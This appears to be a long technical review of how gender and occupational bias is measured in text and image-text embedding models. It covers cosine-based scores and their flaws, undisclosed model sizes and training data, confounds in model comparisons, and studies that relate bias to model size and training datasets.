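Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove that a word's raw association score has a different maximum in each model. Let â be the average of the female words' vectors and b̂ the average of the male words' vectors, after scaling each vector to length 1. Then

s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

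and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the score cannot exceed |â − b̂|. With one word per gender this maximum is √(2 − 2cos(woman, man)), which is 0.32 if "woman" and "man" have a cosine of 0.95 and 1.00 if they have a cosine of 0.50. A model that places the two words close together cannot give any occupation a large score.

Dividing by the maximum leaves cos(w, â − b̂), which always lies between −1 and 1. Apart from the sign, this is the score that Guilbeault and Srinivasa Desikan computed with their gender axis. The division reduces the effect of crowding but doesn't remove it. In the simplified picture above, the factor 1 − c becomes √(1 − c), so E5-large's gaps would shrink to 55% of their size instead of 30%.

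WEAT's effect size cancels both the added c and the factor 1 − c. Schröder and colleagues prove that it ranges from −2 to 2 in every model, and that it can be zero even when individual words are biased. For example, if each of the two sets contains one strongly female and one strongly male occupation, the sets' averages match and the effect size is zero. *The SAME score* (2022) also proves that the effect size does not detect a shift shared by all the words.

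The effect size can also be large when the difference is small but consistent. It grows when the scores within each set become more alike, even if the two sets move no further apart. The single-word version has the same weakness. If an occupation has a cosine of 0.801 with every female word and 0.800 with every male word, its effect size is 2, the largest possible, even though the gap is only 0.001.

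Mean-centring addresses the crowding by subtracting the average vector of a large set of texts from every vector before computing cosines. The result depends on which texts are averaged. Averaging over the occupations themselves removes nearly all of their common shift, because their deviations from their own average add up to zero, whereas averaging over general text preserves whatever shift sets occupations apart from other words. Centring can also change a study's conclusion. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), it made one difference between two models unstable and sometimes reversed it.

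A more drastic remedy is to remove the top components, the directions along which a model's vectors vary most. Parupudi removed ten from each model and measured how well the resulting cosines matched similarity labels for sentence pairs. The average rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42 in the nine models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, most of which were base models. It fell by 0.014 in the other ten, because their top directions carried meaning. E5-large belongs to the second group despite its high average cosine, which suggests that its vectors share a common offset and that centring would suit it better. Parupudi tested only the quality of the similarities, not the effect on bias. If gender is one of the top directions, removing it would also remove the association being measured.

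Researchers can also avoid the scale by ranking items within each model. Ranks stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the order, but they discard the distances between scores, so a model whose gap scores differ only by noise still has a "most female" occupation. Researchers can instead count how many places a CV moves when the name on it changes, which is similar to Wilson and Caliskan's test. This count keeps more of the information and uses a unit that matters to applicants, but it depends on the other CVs, because the same change in cosine moves a CV past more of them when many have similar scores.

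Classifier accuracy is comparable across models too, because it runs from 50% for guessing to 100% for all of them. When Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys left names and pronouns in the biographies, their classifiers recovered gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy from all nine models. The models hardly differ on this measure, but it captures gender leakage, which isn't the same as occupational bias.

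None of these corrections puts scores on a natural common scale, and there may not be one. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) finds that recent embedding models differ in how evenly they spread their vectors, and that the best spread may depend on the task.

### Word lists and the criticism of cosine

Even on a common scale, scores would depend on the test words. If the extra meanings of "man", as an exclamation and a word for humanity, lowered its cosine with every occupation by 0.08, all occupations would move 0.08 towards "woman" in a test with one word pair, but only 0.01 in a test that averages eight pairs. The size of the effect can also differ between models, because informal training text contains more exclamations than an encyclopaedia. A difference between two corpora in how people use "man" could then look like a difference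 in occupational bias.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that many test words share. Parupudi cites a 2022 finding by Zhou and colleagues that cosine similarity is unreliable for very frequent words, and "he", "she" and "man" are among the most frequent in English. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues list sensitivity to word frequency among WEAT's known problems. They also found a different shared error in the Spanish version of WEAT, where nearly all the nouns for science and for the arts were grammatically feminine, including "ciencia" (science) and "novela" (novel). Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so they balanced the lists with adjectives that have both masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica".

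Other critics object to cosine itself. Parupudi also cites a 2024 argument by Steck and colleagues that cosines can be arbitrary in some linear models because equally good solutions give different values. Parupudi's own results are more favorable to cosine. The best of 18 alternative measures beat it by an average of only 0.001 in the ten models with well-spread variance, compared with 0.055 in the other nine. Cosine therefore works well for comparing texts within most contrastively trained models, but that doesn't make it suitable for comparing one model with another. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) concludes that every cosine-based bias score then in use had at least one flaw that made it unreliable for measuring the amount of bias.

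### Do embedding scores predict biased outcomes?

Bias scores may also fail to predict harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues raised or lowered the bias of two older types of word vectors, word2vec and fastText, by removing certain sentences from the training text or by adjusting the finished vectors. They then used the vectors to build systems that either worked out which person a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models, they found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and the bias of the finished system. The pronoun system built on word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but the fastText version showed none, and some hate speech tests gave negative correlations. The team advised researchers to test applications directly.

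Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that WEAT and the pronoun test WinoBias had been measuring different biases. The standard WEAT lists contrast career with family, or mathematics and science with the arts, whereas WinoBias tests stereotypes about male and female jobs. Katô and Miyao instead gave WEAT the occupations from WinoBias and only the pronouns "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". Over 45 sets of vectors for each method, WEAT's correlation with bias in the pronoun system rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the standard lists. A short word list can therefore work if it fits the purpose. Matching the words did little for hate speech detection, where the correlations with gender bias ranged from −0.14 to 0.33.

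The reply shows that mismatched word lists can hide a real link, but not that WEAT can rank independently trained models. Katô and Miyao created the differences in bias by manipulating the job and gender words used in both tests, or words close to them, so the two measures were likely to change together. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the pronoun system's scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences still differed by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

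In both studies, a further system had to learn its task from the word vectors. Search uses the cosines directly, so bias in the embeddings is more likely to carry over to the results. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, using three models that place images and text in one space. In one experiment, they measured whether each photo of a face lay closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, then retrieved the 500 closest texts for each photo and averaged their pleasantness. Across 114 such analyses, the correlation between the embedding score and the outcome averaged 0.83.

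Part of this correlation is expected because the same cosines determine both measures, but they also determine the results of a CV search. The larger limitation is that Ghate and colleagues correlated items within each model. Their result suggests that a model's gender gap scores can indicate which occupations its search results will skew, but not which of two models will skew them more. They also found a stronger link in larger and better-performing models, so the same embedding score could mean more biased results in a larger model. Three models are too few to establish that, and the tests concerned race, gender and pleasantness, not occupations.

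The evidence for language models is also mixed. According to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), studies of fine-tuned models have found weak links between a model's internal bias and its outcomes, while some studies of prompted models and of summarisation have found stronger ones. Most of this work does not compare models, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared eight chat models using Chilean surnames that signal social class. Each model first guessed the status of people with each surname, then scored otherwise identical applicants for opportunities such as jobs and fellowships. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet scored the applicants almost equally. Across the eight models, the correlation between how strongly a model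 linked surnames to status and how differently it scored applicants was 0.20. With so few models, only a correlation above about 0.71 would be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible.

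## What else differs between the systems compared

Even with scores on one scale, researchers need to know each model's size and training data to tell whether either explains a difference in bias. The models should also be alike in other respects. Commercial embedding models rarely meet either condition.

### What developers disclose

The table shows what developers report in their main documentation for some of the models in the published comparisons and for newer models. A dash means the developer doesn't report that information there.

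| Model | Parameters | Base model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada-002 (OpenAI, 2022) | – | – | – |
| text-embedding-3-small and -large (OpenAI, 2024) | – | – | no knowledge of events after September 2021 |
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere, 2023) | – | – | nearly 1 billion English text pairs |
| Embed 5 Pro and Fast (Cohere, 2026) | about 2.4 billion and 1 billion | – | – |
| Gemini Embedding 2 (Google, 2026) | – | Gemini | text, code, documents, images, audio and video |
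| voyage-4-large (Voyage AI, 2026) | – | – | – |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (Google, 2026, open) | 740 million | Gemma 4 | text, code, images, audio and video |

Among the closed models here, only Embed 5 has a public parameter count, which Cohere gives on its model page. The figure of 1 billion pairs for the older Cohere model comes from *Cohere embed v3 english*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue that gives the amount of contrastive data but not its composition. Google's *EmbeddingGemma* page is more precise about size and adds that the part of the model that handles text and code has only 270 million parameters.

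Neither embedding dimension nor price is a reliable guide to a model's size, though outsiders sometimes try to infer size from them. In *What version of GPT is `text-embedding-ada-002` based on?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that ada-002 has 1,536 dimensions, which matches none of the company's earlier GPT-3 embedding models. According to OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), text-embedding-3-large costs 6.5 times as much as text-embedding-3-small. But ada-002 cost five times as much as text-embedding-3-small despite its lower benchmark scores, so price may reflect efficiency or business strategy as much as size.

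Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. Voyage AI's *voyage-4-nano*, a small open model, has 180 million parameters in its main network and another 160 million in the table that turns tokens into vectors, so its size is 180 or 340 million depending on whether the table is counted. The company's largest model, *voyage-4-large*, is a mixture of experts, which means that only some of its parameters are active for any one token. MongoDB's *Breaking the Dense Ceiling* (2026) puts that share at a tenth, but MongoDB, which owns Voyage AI, gives the model's size only relative to other models. The total count should matter if bias depends on how much a model can store, and the active count should matter if bias depends on the computation per token.

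Training data are even harder to determine. In *Gemini Embedding*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in some detail how they trained an earlier Google model. They used a web corpus of around a billion titles and passages, then academic datasets and synthetic search queries. Gemini wrote the queries and filtered out poor examples. They don't describe the gender content of any of these data. They also averaged the parameters of several training runs, some of which deliberately used different data, so the finished model doesn't correspond to a single training set.

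An outsider can't fill these gaps by testing. Open weights reveal the number of parameters, but only the developer can reveal the corpus.

### Why nine models cannot identify a cause

Five of the nine models that Rakivnenko and colleagues compared are closed. OpenAI and Cohere give no size for theirs, and AI21, Amazon and Voyage AI don't seem to have published any either. That leaves the four models with public weights:

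| Model | Parameters | Architecture | Trained for embedding | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 | 66 million | encoder | yes, for search | English |
| bge-large-zh-v1.5 | about 330 million | encoder | yes | Chinese |
| bert-large | about 330 million | encoder | no | English |
| Llama-2-70b | 70 billion | decoder | no | English |

The usual tool for separating several causes is regression, which estimates how much a score changes with one factor when the others stay fixed. A simple version for these models would be

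score = a + b × log(size) + c × decoder + d × embedding training

where "decoder" and "embedding training" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With four unknowns and four models, this equation fits any four scores perfectly, even random ones. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that size matters.

The estimate of b would also depend on a single comparison, between msmarco-distilbert and bge-large-zh, the only two models that differ in size but have the same values for the other two factors. But msmarco-distilbert is an English model, and bge-large-zh is a Chinese model that the researchers tested on English words. Adding language to the equation gives five unknowns for four models, so infinitely many answers fit the data equally well. If the two scores differed by 0.10, size could account for the whole difference, language could account for all of it, or size could add 0.30 while language subtracted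 0.20.

Testing 58 occupations makes each model's score more precise than testing a few would, but it doesn't separate the effects of size, data and architecture, because it doesn't add any models that combine them differently.

Even if all the companies published their models' sizes, nine models would be a small sample. A correlation between size and bias would need to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.95 for four models. A researcher who tested six unrelated factors one at a time would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one "significant" result by luck.

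Comparing two sizes from the same company can understate the effect of size if the models share an embedding space. According to Cohere's *Embed 5* announcement, the Pro and Fast models share one, so customers can store documents with one model and search them with the other. For this to work, both models must place "nurse" in roughly the same direction, so they would probably have similar gender gap scores even if size had a large effect on models trained independently. The Voyage 4 models also share a space, and only the largest uses a mixture-of-experts design, so size is confounded with architecture.

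Developers sometimes have models suited to this comparison in-house. MongoDB trained conventional models of several sizes with the same recipe as voyage-4-large, but reported their retrieval accuracy, not their bias. To measure their bias, an outsider would need access to those models or would have to train a similar series.

### Two models with the same pretraining text

Bert-large and msmarco-distilbert trace back to the same pretraining corpus, English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so comparing them appears to test the effect of size with the data held constant. The smaller model, msmarco-distilbert, had the stronger and more stereotypical associations. In it, "nurse" and "housekeeper" scored above +0.40, and "receptionist", "socialite" and "nanny" scored above +0.20, whereas in bert-large most occupations leaned male.

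The two models differ in at least four ways:

- Size: bert-large has about five times as many parameters and 24 layers instead of 6.
- Distillation: DistilBERT learned partly by imitating the predictions of a larger model. That model was BERT-base, not bert-large.
- Search training: developers then trained DistilBERT on queries from the Bing search engine and matching passages, a dataset called MS MARCO. Nobody trained bert-large to embed whole texts.
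- Pooling: msmarco-distilbert averages its token vectors. Rakivnenko and colleagues don't report how they combined those of bert-large.

Any of these could explain the contrast. The search queries are also training data, so the two models don't share all their training text. The comparison shows that models with the same pretraining corpus need not have similar bias scores, but it can't separate an effect of size from an effect of later training.

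Both models are open, so outsiders can test much of this themselves. Using the original DistilBERT, which lacks the search training, would remove the training difference, and averaging the token vectors in both models would remove the pooling difference. The models would still differ in both size and distillation. Testing BERT-base as well would help separate those two, since it is smaller than bert-large but not distilled.

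### Models used outside their purpose

The Chinese model is the clearest mismatch in the nine-model comparison. Its vocabulary consists mainly of Chinese characters, so a word such as "sheriff" is probably split into fragments that were rare in its training data. Its position at the female end may reflect this splitting more than how the training text describes sheriffs. Using the English version that BAAI also publishes would easily remove this confound. A researcher could instead test the Chinese version with Chinese job titles, but the result would then also depend on the translations.

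Llama-2-70b and bert-large are base models, and their training never required cosine similarity to reflect meaning. A low or odd score may therefore be a poor measurement of a strong association. Researchers can avoid this problem by leaving base models out of a ranking of embedding models, or by using word probabilities instead of cosine similarity.

### Prefixes and pooling

Many embedding models are meant to be used with a prefix, a short text that indicates what kind of input follows. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes training that adds a task description such as "question answering" to queries but not to the passages they should match. Microsoft's E5 models use the prefixes "query:" and "passage:". VIPS's teaching page *Cohere Embed v3* lists four input types for Cohere's model: search query, search document, classification and clustering.

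The same word can therefore have several vectors in one model. In a CV search, the vacancy would normally be the query and the CVs the documents. A bias test has no such obvious division, since neither "nurse" nor "woman" is a query. Neither Rakivnenko and colleagues nor Chuthamsatid and colleagues report which prefixes or input types they used.

Leaving out the prefix may also affect some models more than others. Shanbhogue and colleagues randomly dropped the task description while training Gemini Embedding 2, so its training included inputs without one. An outsider can largely remove this confound by running the test with each documented setting and reporting all the results. The query and document settings are the relevant ones for a claim about CV search.

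Pooling is less of a problem in finished embedding models, because the developer has chosen the pooling rule and trained the model with it. Google's *Gemma explained* calls averaging the most common approach. A base model has no official rule, so the tester has to choose one, and the choice matters most for single words. BERT adds one special token before the text and one after it. If a tester averages all the vectors, a one-token word makes up only a third of the average, while a four-token word makes up two thirds.

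Because Llama 2 is a decoder, its start token has the same vector in every text. That vector makes up half of the average for a one-token word but a fifth for a four-token word. Testers can check how much this matters by trying several pooling rules. If the ranking of occupations changes, they shouldn't attribute the ranking to the model's size or data.

### Tokenisation and vector length

Models also split words differently, and occupation names differ in length. These differences may have affected the Llama-2-70b results. Rakivnenko and colleagues give "guidance counselor", "construction worker" and "supervisor" as examples of occupations with strong female associations in that model. Their examples of much weaker associations, "boss", "cook" and "baker", are all shorter. Six examples can't establish a pattern, but the model may have placed longer texts closer to the female words for reasons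 unrelated to gender.

A simple check is to score phrases of similar length that are unrelated to work, such as "kitchen table". A researcher can also restrict the test to occupations that are a single token in every model, though this leaves a shorter and less varied list. This restriction requires public tokenisers, which some closed models have. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* guide, for example, names the tokeniser for its text-embedding-3 models and gives code for counting tokens.

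Vector length can differ too. Chuthamsatid and colleagues list 300 dimensions for Google's text-embedding-004, whose full vectors have 768, so they may have tested a shortened version. Shortening the vectors could change the gender gaps even though the model is the same. Using full-length vectors for every model avoids this, although full length still differs between models.

### Undocumented debiasing

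A developer may have reduced gender bias on purpose without describing how. Google's *EmbeddingGemma model card* mentions filtering the training data for "content quality and safety", which could have removed sexist text or had no effect on occupational bias. The low scores of voyage-01 and AI21's model could come from deliberate debiasing, balanced training text or a narrow range of cosine similarities.

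Debiasing could also make a standard test misleading. Gonen and Goldberg argued in a 2019 paper, cited by Rakivnenko and colleagues, that debiasing methods for word vectors hide gender bias without removing it. If a developer adjusted a model until "nurse" was equally close to "woman" and "man", biographies of nurses might still be closer to biographies of women. An outsider can look for this by comparing gender gap scores with tests on longer texts. A large mismatch would suggest hidden bias but not prove it, and only the developer can say whether it debiased the model.

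### Changes behind the interface

Users of a closed model send text to a company's server and receive a vector, so they can't see whether the model has changed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that customers using the general name "gpt-3.5-turbo" for its chat model would move automatically to a newer version two weeks after its launch. But embedding models usually have a fixed version in their names, and companies have a good reason to keep them stable, since customers' stored vectors would no longer match new ones if the model changed.

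A model may also change while keeping the same name. Cohere's model page now lists both text and images as inputs for embed-english-v3.0, whereas the VIPS teaching page lists only text. That page may be incomplete, and adding image input would not necessarily change the vectors for text. Researchers can detect changes in the vectors by embedding the same few hundred words at intervals and comparing the results.

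Withdrawal is harder to deal with, because once a company withdraws a closed model, nobody outside can run a new test on it. When Amazon's cloud service launched Cohere's Embed v4 in April 2025, it guaranteed the model for only a year, according to AWS's *Embed v4* page. In 2026, OpenAI mistakenly told customers that it would shut down text-embedding-3-small, then corrected itself, as users reported in *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation*. Researchers can protect their results by publishing the vectors along with the date and settings, which lets others try a different bias score on the same words, though testing new words would still require the model.

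## Open models whose size and training corpus are known

Many developers of open models publish the parameter count and the name of the training corpus, so outsiders can study how bias relates to size and data without training models themselves. They can compare small and large versions within a model family, which usually share a corpus and a design, or pool models from many developers and use regression to estimate how much of the variation in bias is associated with each factor. The within-family evidence comes from language models, and the largest regression covers models that embed images and text together.

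### Small and large versions of the same language model

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, compared two sizes of RoBERTa, three of DeBERTa (another variant of BERT) and three of Google's T5. In the notation b(N, D, R), comparing models within a family changes N but keeps D and most of R the same.

They first gave RoBERTa and T5 the prompt "[blank] worked as a nurse", replacing "nurse" with each occupation in turn, and computed the pronoun score of Kurita and colleagues. A positive score meant that the model favoured the pronoun matching the occupation's majority gender in US labour statistics. The average score rose with size in both families. The share of occupations with a positive score also rose in T5 but was the same in both RoBERTa models, so the larger RoBERTa's stereotypes were stronger but not more numerous. Two other wordings of the prompt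 gave nearly the same trends. They could not run this test on DeBERTa because of a software problem.

The second test, Winogender, covers all three families and uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "she" or "he" will need more time, and the model has to work out that the pronoun refers to the engineer. A model makes a gender error if its answer changes with the pronoun. Larger models made fewer gender errors in every family, which seems to contradict the results of the first test.

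Tal and colleagues then looked at what kinds of errors remained. They called a gender error stereotyped if the model failed on the sentence that went against the stereotype but got the paired sentence that matched it right. They called the opposite case anti-stereotyped.

| Model | Stereotyped share of all errors | Anti-stereotyped share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa base | 0.17 | 0.03 |
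| DeBERTa large | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| DeBERTa xlarge | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| T5 base | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| T5 large | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| T5 3B | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The share of errors that were stereotyped rose with model size in all three families, but this doesn't mean that larger models made more stereotyped errors. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors, 17 of them stereotyped, and a large one makes 30, 12 of them stereotyped, the share rises from 0.17 to 0.40 while the number falls by five. Larger models probably stop making errors that come from misreading the sentence, while errors that come from stereotypes are harder to get rid of.

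Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models behave with more bias. The pronoun test supports this as far as the strength of the association between occupations and gender is concerned, but people whom such a system misreads would still be better off with the larger model.

In the same table, DeBERTa's stereotyped share rises by 0.24 from its smallest version to its largest, while the three base models differ by at most 0.08 despite their different corpora and architectures. This rough comparison suggests that size is a substantial factor on this measure. But each size was pretrained only once, and the researchers kept only the best of five fine-tuning runs, so it's unclear how much the shares would vary between seeds.

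### Trends that depend on the test

Steinborn, Maronikolakis and Schütze (2023), in *Politeness Stereotypes and Attack Vectors*, found a weaker trend in Japanese and Korean. They took the ten most downloaded fill-in-the-blank models for each language and had them fill in the speaker of sentences such as "(I) will study", written at different levels of politeness. "He" was more likely than "she" in all the Korean models and in seven of the Japanese ones. Larger models leaned more towards "he", but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.63 for Japanese and 0.31 for Korean).

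With ten models, those p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.17 and 0.36, and a correlation would need to exceed 0.63 to be significant. The models also came from different developers and were trained on different corpora, so this isn't a within-family comparison. Each model's score was that of its most male-leaning sentence out of roughly 4,000. A single extreme value is noisy and reflects a general preference for "he" more than any stereotype about particular activities.

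The most recent evidence concerns chat models. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, tested 19 open models on five bias benchmarks in two formats. In the comparative format, the model chose between two options, such as a man and a woman. In the isolated format, it answered yes or no about one option at a time. The researchers measured bias as the absolute difference between how often the model favoured one option and how often it favoured the other.

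For the size analysis, they used 12 models, two sizes from each of six families. All are dense models, not mixtures of experts. The last column of the table counts the families in which the larger model had the wider gap, based on the comparative scores they list for each model.

| Benchmark (gender) | What the model decides | Correlation with size, comparative | Correlation with size, isolated | Larger model had the wider gap |
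|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | which sentence is odder, the stereotyped or the anti-stereotyped one | 0.69 | 0.68 | 4 of 6 |
| RedditBias | the same, with sentences based on Reddit posts | 0.71 | 0.46 | 6 of 6 |
| BBQ | who fits a description when the text doesn't say | 0.20 | −0.24 | 4 of 6 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | who should receive a benefit | 0.82 | 0.02 | 6 of 6 |
| DecodingTrust | who probably wrote a toxic sentence | 0.33 | −0.35 | 6 of 6 |

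With 12 models, only correlations above about 0.58 are significant, so whether size correlates significantly with bias depends on the benchmark and the format. BBQ, which includes questions such as who the secretary was, comes closest to measuring occupational bias, and it has the weakest comparative correlation. DiscrimEvalGen has the strongest, but most models favoured women on that benchmark, so larger models tended to show a stronger gender preference there, not a stronger traditional stereotype.

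On DecodingTrust, the correlation between model size and the gap is not significant, yet the larger model had the wider gap in all six families. The correlation pools the families, so differences between them can hide a trend within each. Pooling can also exaggerate a trend, because the two largest models, at 70 billion parameters, are both based on Llama, and anything peculiar to Llama counts as an effect of size.

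If size had no effect, all six pairs would differ in the same direction by chance on about one benchmark in 32. Some of the differences are tiny, though, such as 93.0% against 93.2% for one pair on DecodingTrust. The pairs also aren't fully independent, because two of the families are DeepSeek's retrained versions of Llama and Qwen models.

Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the trend. Larger models can memorise more of the stereotypes in their training text, and they are better at step-by-step reasoning, which widened the gaps in the comparative format. Only the first reason could apply to an embedding model, because it returns a vector without writing out any reasoning.

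Their results also depend on the definition of size. Across all 19 models, including mixture-of-experts models, the correlation for DiscrimEvalGen was 0.34 with total parameters but 0.84 with active parameters. Someone comparing voyage-4-large with other models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which count they used.

### The missing test of embedding models

No one seems to have published a test of occupational gender bias that compares different sizes of E5, BGE, Qwen3 Embedding or OpenAI's text-embedding-3. Rakivnenko and colleagues compared nine models, but no two were different sizes from the same family.

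The nearest result comes from a hiring simulation by Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, where the gap between men and women was wider with text-embedding-3-large than with text-embedding-3-small. That comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the scoring systems were tuned separately and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the models' training data.

Testing an open model family would take little compute. With 58 occupations and a dozen gender words, the tester would embed 70 short texts with each of three sizes of Qwen3 Embedding. The tester would have to standardise the gender gap scores, because the embedding dimension grows with the number of parameters. The result would show the effect of size for one corpus and one training recipe, so the test would be worth repeating with BGE and E5.

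### Image-text models

The best evidence from comparisons that also vary the training data comes from CLIP models, named after a system that OpenAI released in 2021. A CLIP model has one encoder for images and another for text. It is trained contrastively, as text embedding models are, but on images paired with their captions.

Developers have released well over a hundred CLIP models with documented sizes and datasets. But these models learn from captions, which mostly describe what a picture shows and so poorly represent the text that embedding models learn from. Bias tests of CLIP models also rarely concern occupations.

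Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of nine such models in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*. They searched a collection of face photos with queries about character, such as "a photo of a clever person", and measured how far the gender mix of the top 1,000 results differed from the desired mix. If the desired mix is an even split, a score of 0.20 means about 61% of the results show one gender. They chose this measure because WEAT's effect size was too sensitive to the architecture, the set of photos and small changes in wording.

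Four models trained on 400 million image-caption pairs had an average bias score of 0.20, four trained on 15 million pairs averaged 0.24, and a ninth trained on 5.6 million scored 0.29. Berg and colleagues concluded that larger datasets go with less bias. But the three sizes came from three different datasets, so the result could equally reflect what each dataset contained. The ninth model also learned from video, unlike the others.

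The training method mattered about as much as the data. Two of the models trained on 15 million pairs also had a training task that used only the images. They scored 0.23 and 0.21, while the otherwise matching models without that task each scored 0.26.

### A regression over 131 models

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, assembled a much larger collection than Berg's: 131 CLIP models with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. (This is a different study from the one on image retrieval by Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues.) They ran 26 association tests on each model, which gave 3,406 effect sizes, and fitted this equation:

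dᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁ log(parameters) + β₂ architecture + β₃ dataset + β₄ log(dataset size) + u₀ⱼ + u₁ⱼ log(parameters) + u₂ⱼ log(dataset size) + εᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is one effect size, and j is the group of tests it belongs to, such as text-only gender tests. The β terms are the average effects over all groups. The u terms let the starting level and the effects of model size and dataset size vary by group, and ε is the unexplained variation. The architecture and dataset terms are sets of yes-or-no variables, one for each family of architectures or datasets. The researchers had to merge individual architectures and datasets into families because the calculation didn't converge otherwise.

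Each dataset coefficient is a difference from CC12M, a set of 12 million pairs that the researchers expected to produce the least bias. A coefficient of 0.61 means that a model trained on a given dataset would have an average effect size 0.61 higher than a model trained on CC12M, if all other variables in the equation were equal.

| Dataset family | Coefficient | How its makers selected the pairs |
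|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.61 | a neural network picks high-quality pairs |
| CommonPool | 0.40 | web pages, with basic safety filters and duplicates removed |
| Merged-2B | 0.40 | a mixture of public web sources |
| WebLI | 0.39 | web pages in more than 100 languages |
| DataComp | 0.36 | the better pairs from CommonPool |
| OpenAI's dataset | 0.35 | captions containing listed words or names, with a cap for each |
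| LAION | 0.33 | pairs whose image and text an existing CLIP model rates as similar |
| MetaCLIP | 0.31 | web pages, balanced by topic |
| CC12M | 0 (reference) | filtered web pages, with people's names replaced by a placeholder |

All eight coefficients are significant at p < 0.01. The effects of parameter count, architecture and dataset size are not significant. Ghate and colleagues conclude that the choice of dataset matters most and that more parameters or more data do not by themselves raise or lower bias.

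The coefficients are fairly large relative to the standard deviation of all the effect sizes, which is about 0.77. But apart from DFN, they lie between 0.31 and 0.40. Most of the apparent effect of data therefore comes from the difference between CC12M and the other datasets, and from DFN, the one outlier. The researchers suggest that CC12M may score low because names in it were replaced with a placeholder, but they didn't test this.

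The regression's baseline, CC12M, may be unreliable because it probably rests on only one or two models. A later study of 194 models from the same public collection lists every dataset that at least three of its models used, and CC12M is not among them. If the CC12M models happened to score 0.10 too low, all eight coefficients would be 0.10 too high, though the differences between them would stay the same.

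The p-values are probably too low as well. The equation groups the scores by test but has no term for the model, so it treats the 26 scores from one model as largely independent. If a model tends to score high on many tests, the effective sample size is closer to 131, the number of models, than to 3,406, the number of scores.

The biggest problem for studying occupational bias is that all 26 tests measure associations with pleasantness, not occupations. Only six are about gender, and they measure whether a model places women closer than men to pleasant words or images. Eight compare flowers with insects or musical instruments with weapons, and the rest are about race and age. The published coefficients average over all 26 tests, so a dataset could have a high coefficient without increasing any association between gender and work.

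The equation already has a term for each dataset family, so the dataset size term mainly reflects differences within a family, such as between LAION's 400 million and 2 billion pairs. It provides little evidence about whether CC12M scores low because it is small.

This helps explain the disagreement with Berg and colleagues, who compared whole datasets and could not separate the effect of size from that of contents. Their most biased model used an earlier dataset from the same Conceptual Captions series as CC12M, so a dataset's place in one ranking may not hold in another.

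### Why filtered data looks worse in one study and better in another

The 194-model study, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, seems to contradict Ghate's result on filtering. It used three tests:

- ImageNet measures ordinary accuracy at recognising objects.
- CelebA asks whether a person in a photo has blond hair. Blond men are rare in the photos, so a model that relies on gender will misclassify them.
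- UrbanCars asks whether a car is a city or a country type, while both the background and a nearby object may point to the wrong answer. It has nothing to do with gender.

For the last two, the researchers reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst. In CelebA, that group is usually blond men. Higher numbers are better throughout.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
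|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size grows (percentage points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models recognised objects better but did no better on UrbanCars. Models trained on more data did better on all three tests. Filtering the training data also seemed to help. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset related to DFN, averaged 79% on UrbanCars, compared with 54% for models trained on an unfiltered web dataset of similar size.

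Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but part of it may come from the architecture or from other changes to the data. DFNDR-2B was created for the MobileCLIP2 models, and creating it involved more than filtering. On CelebA, the only test here that involves gender, models trained on these two datasets scored almost the same, 78.0% and 77.7%.

The results conflict most clearly on DFN, which has the highest bias coefficient in Ghate's regression. Yet models trained on DFN-5B, the larger DFN dataset, had the second-highest average on UrbanCars and the highest on CelebA. Both results can be right, because a strong association does not necessarily produce wrong answers.

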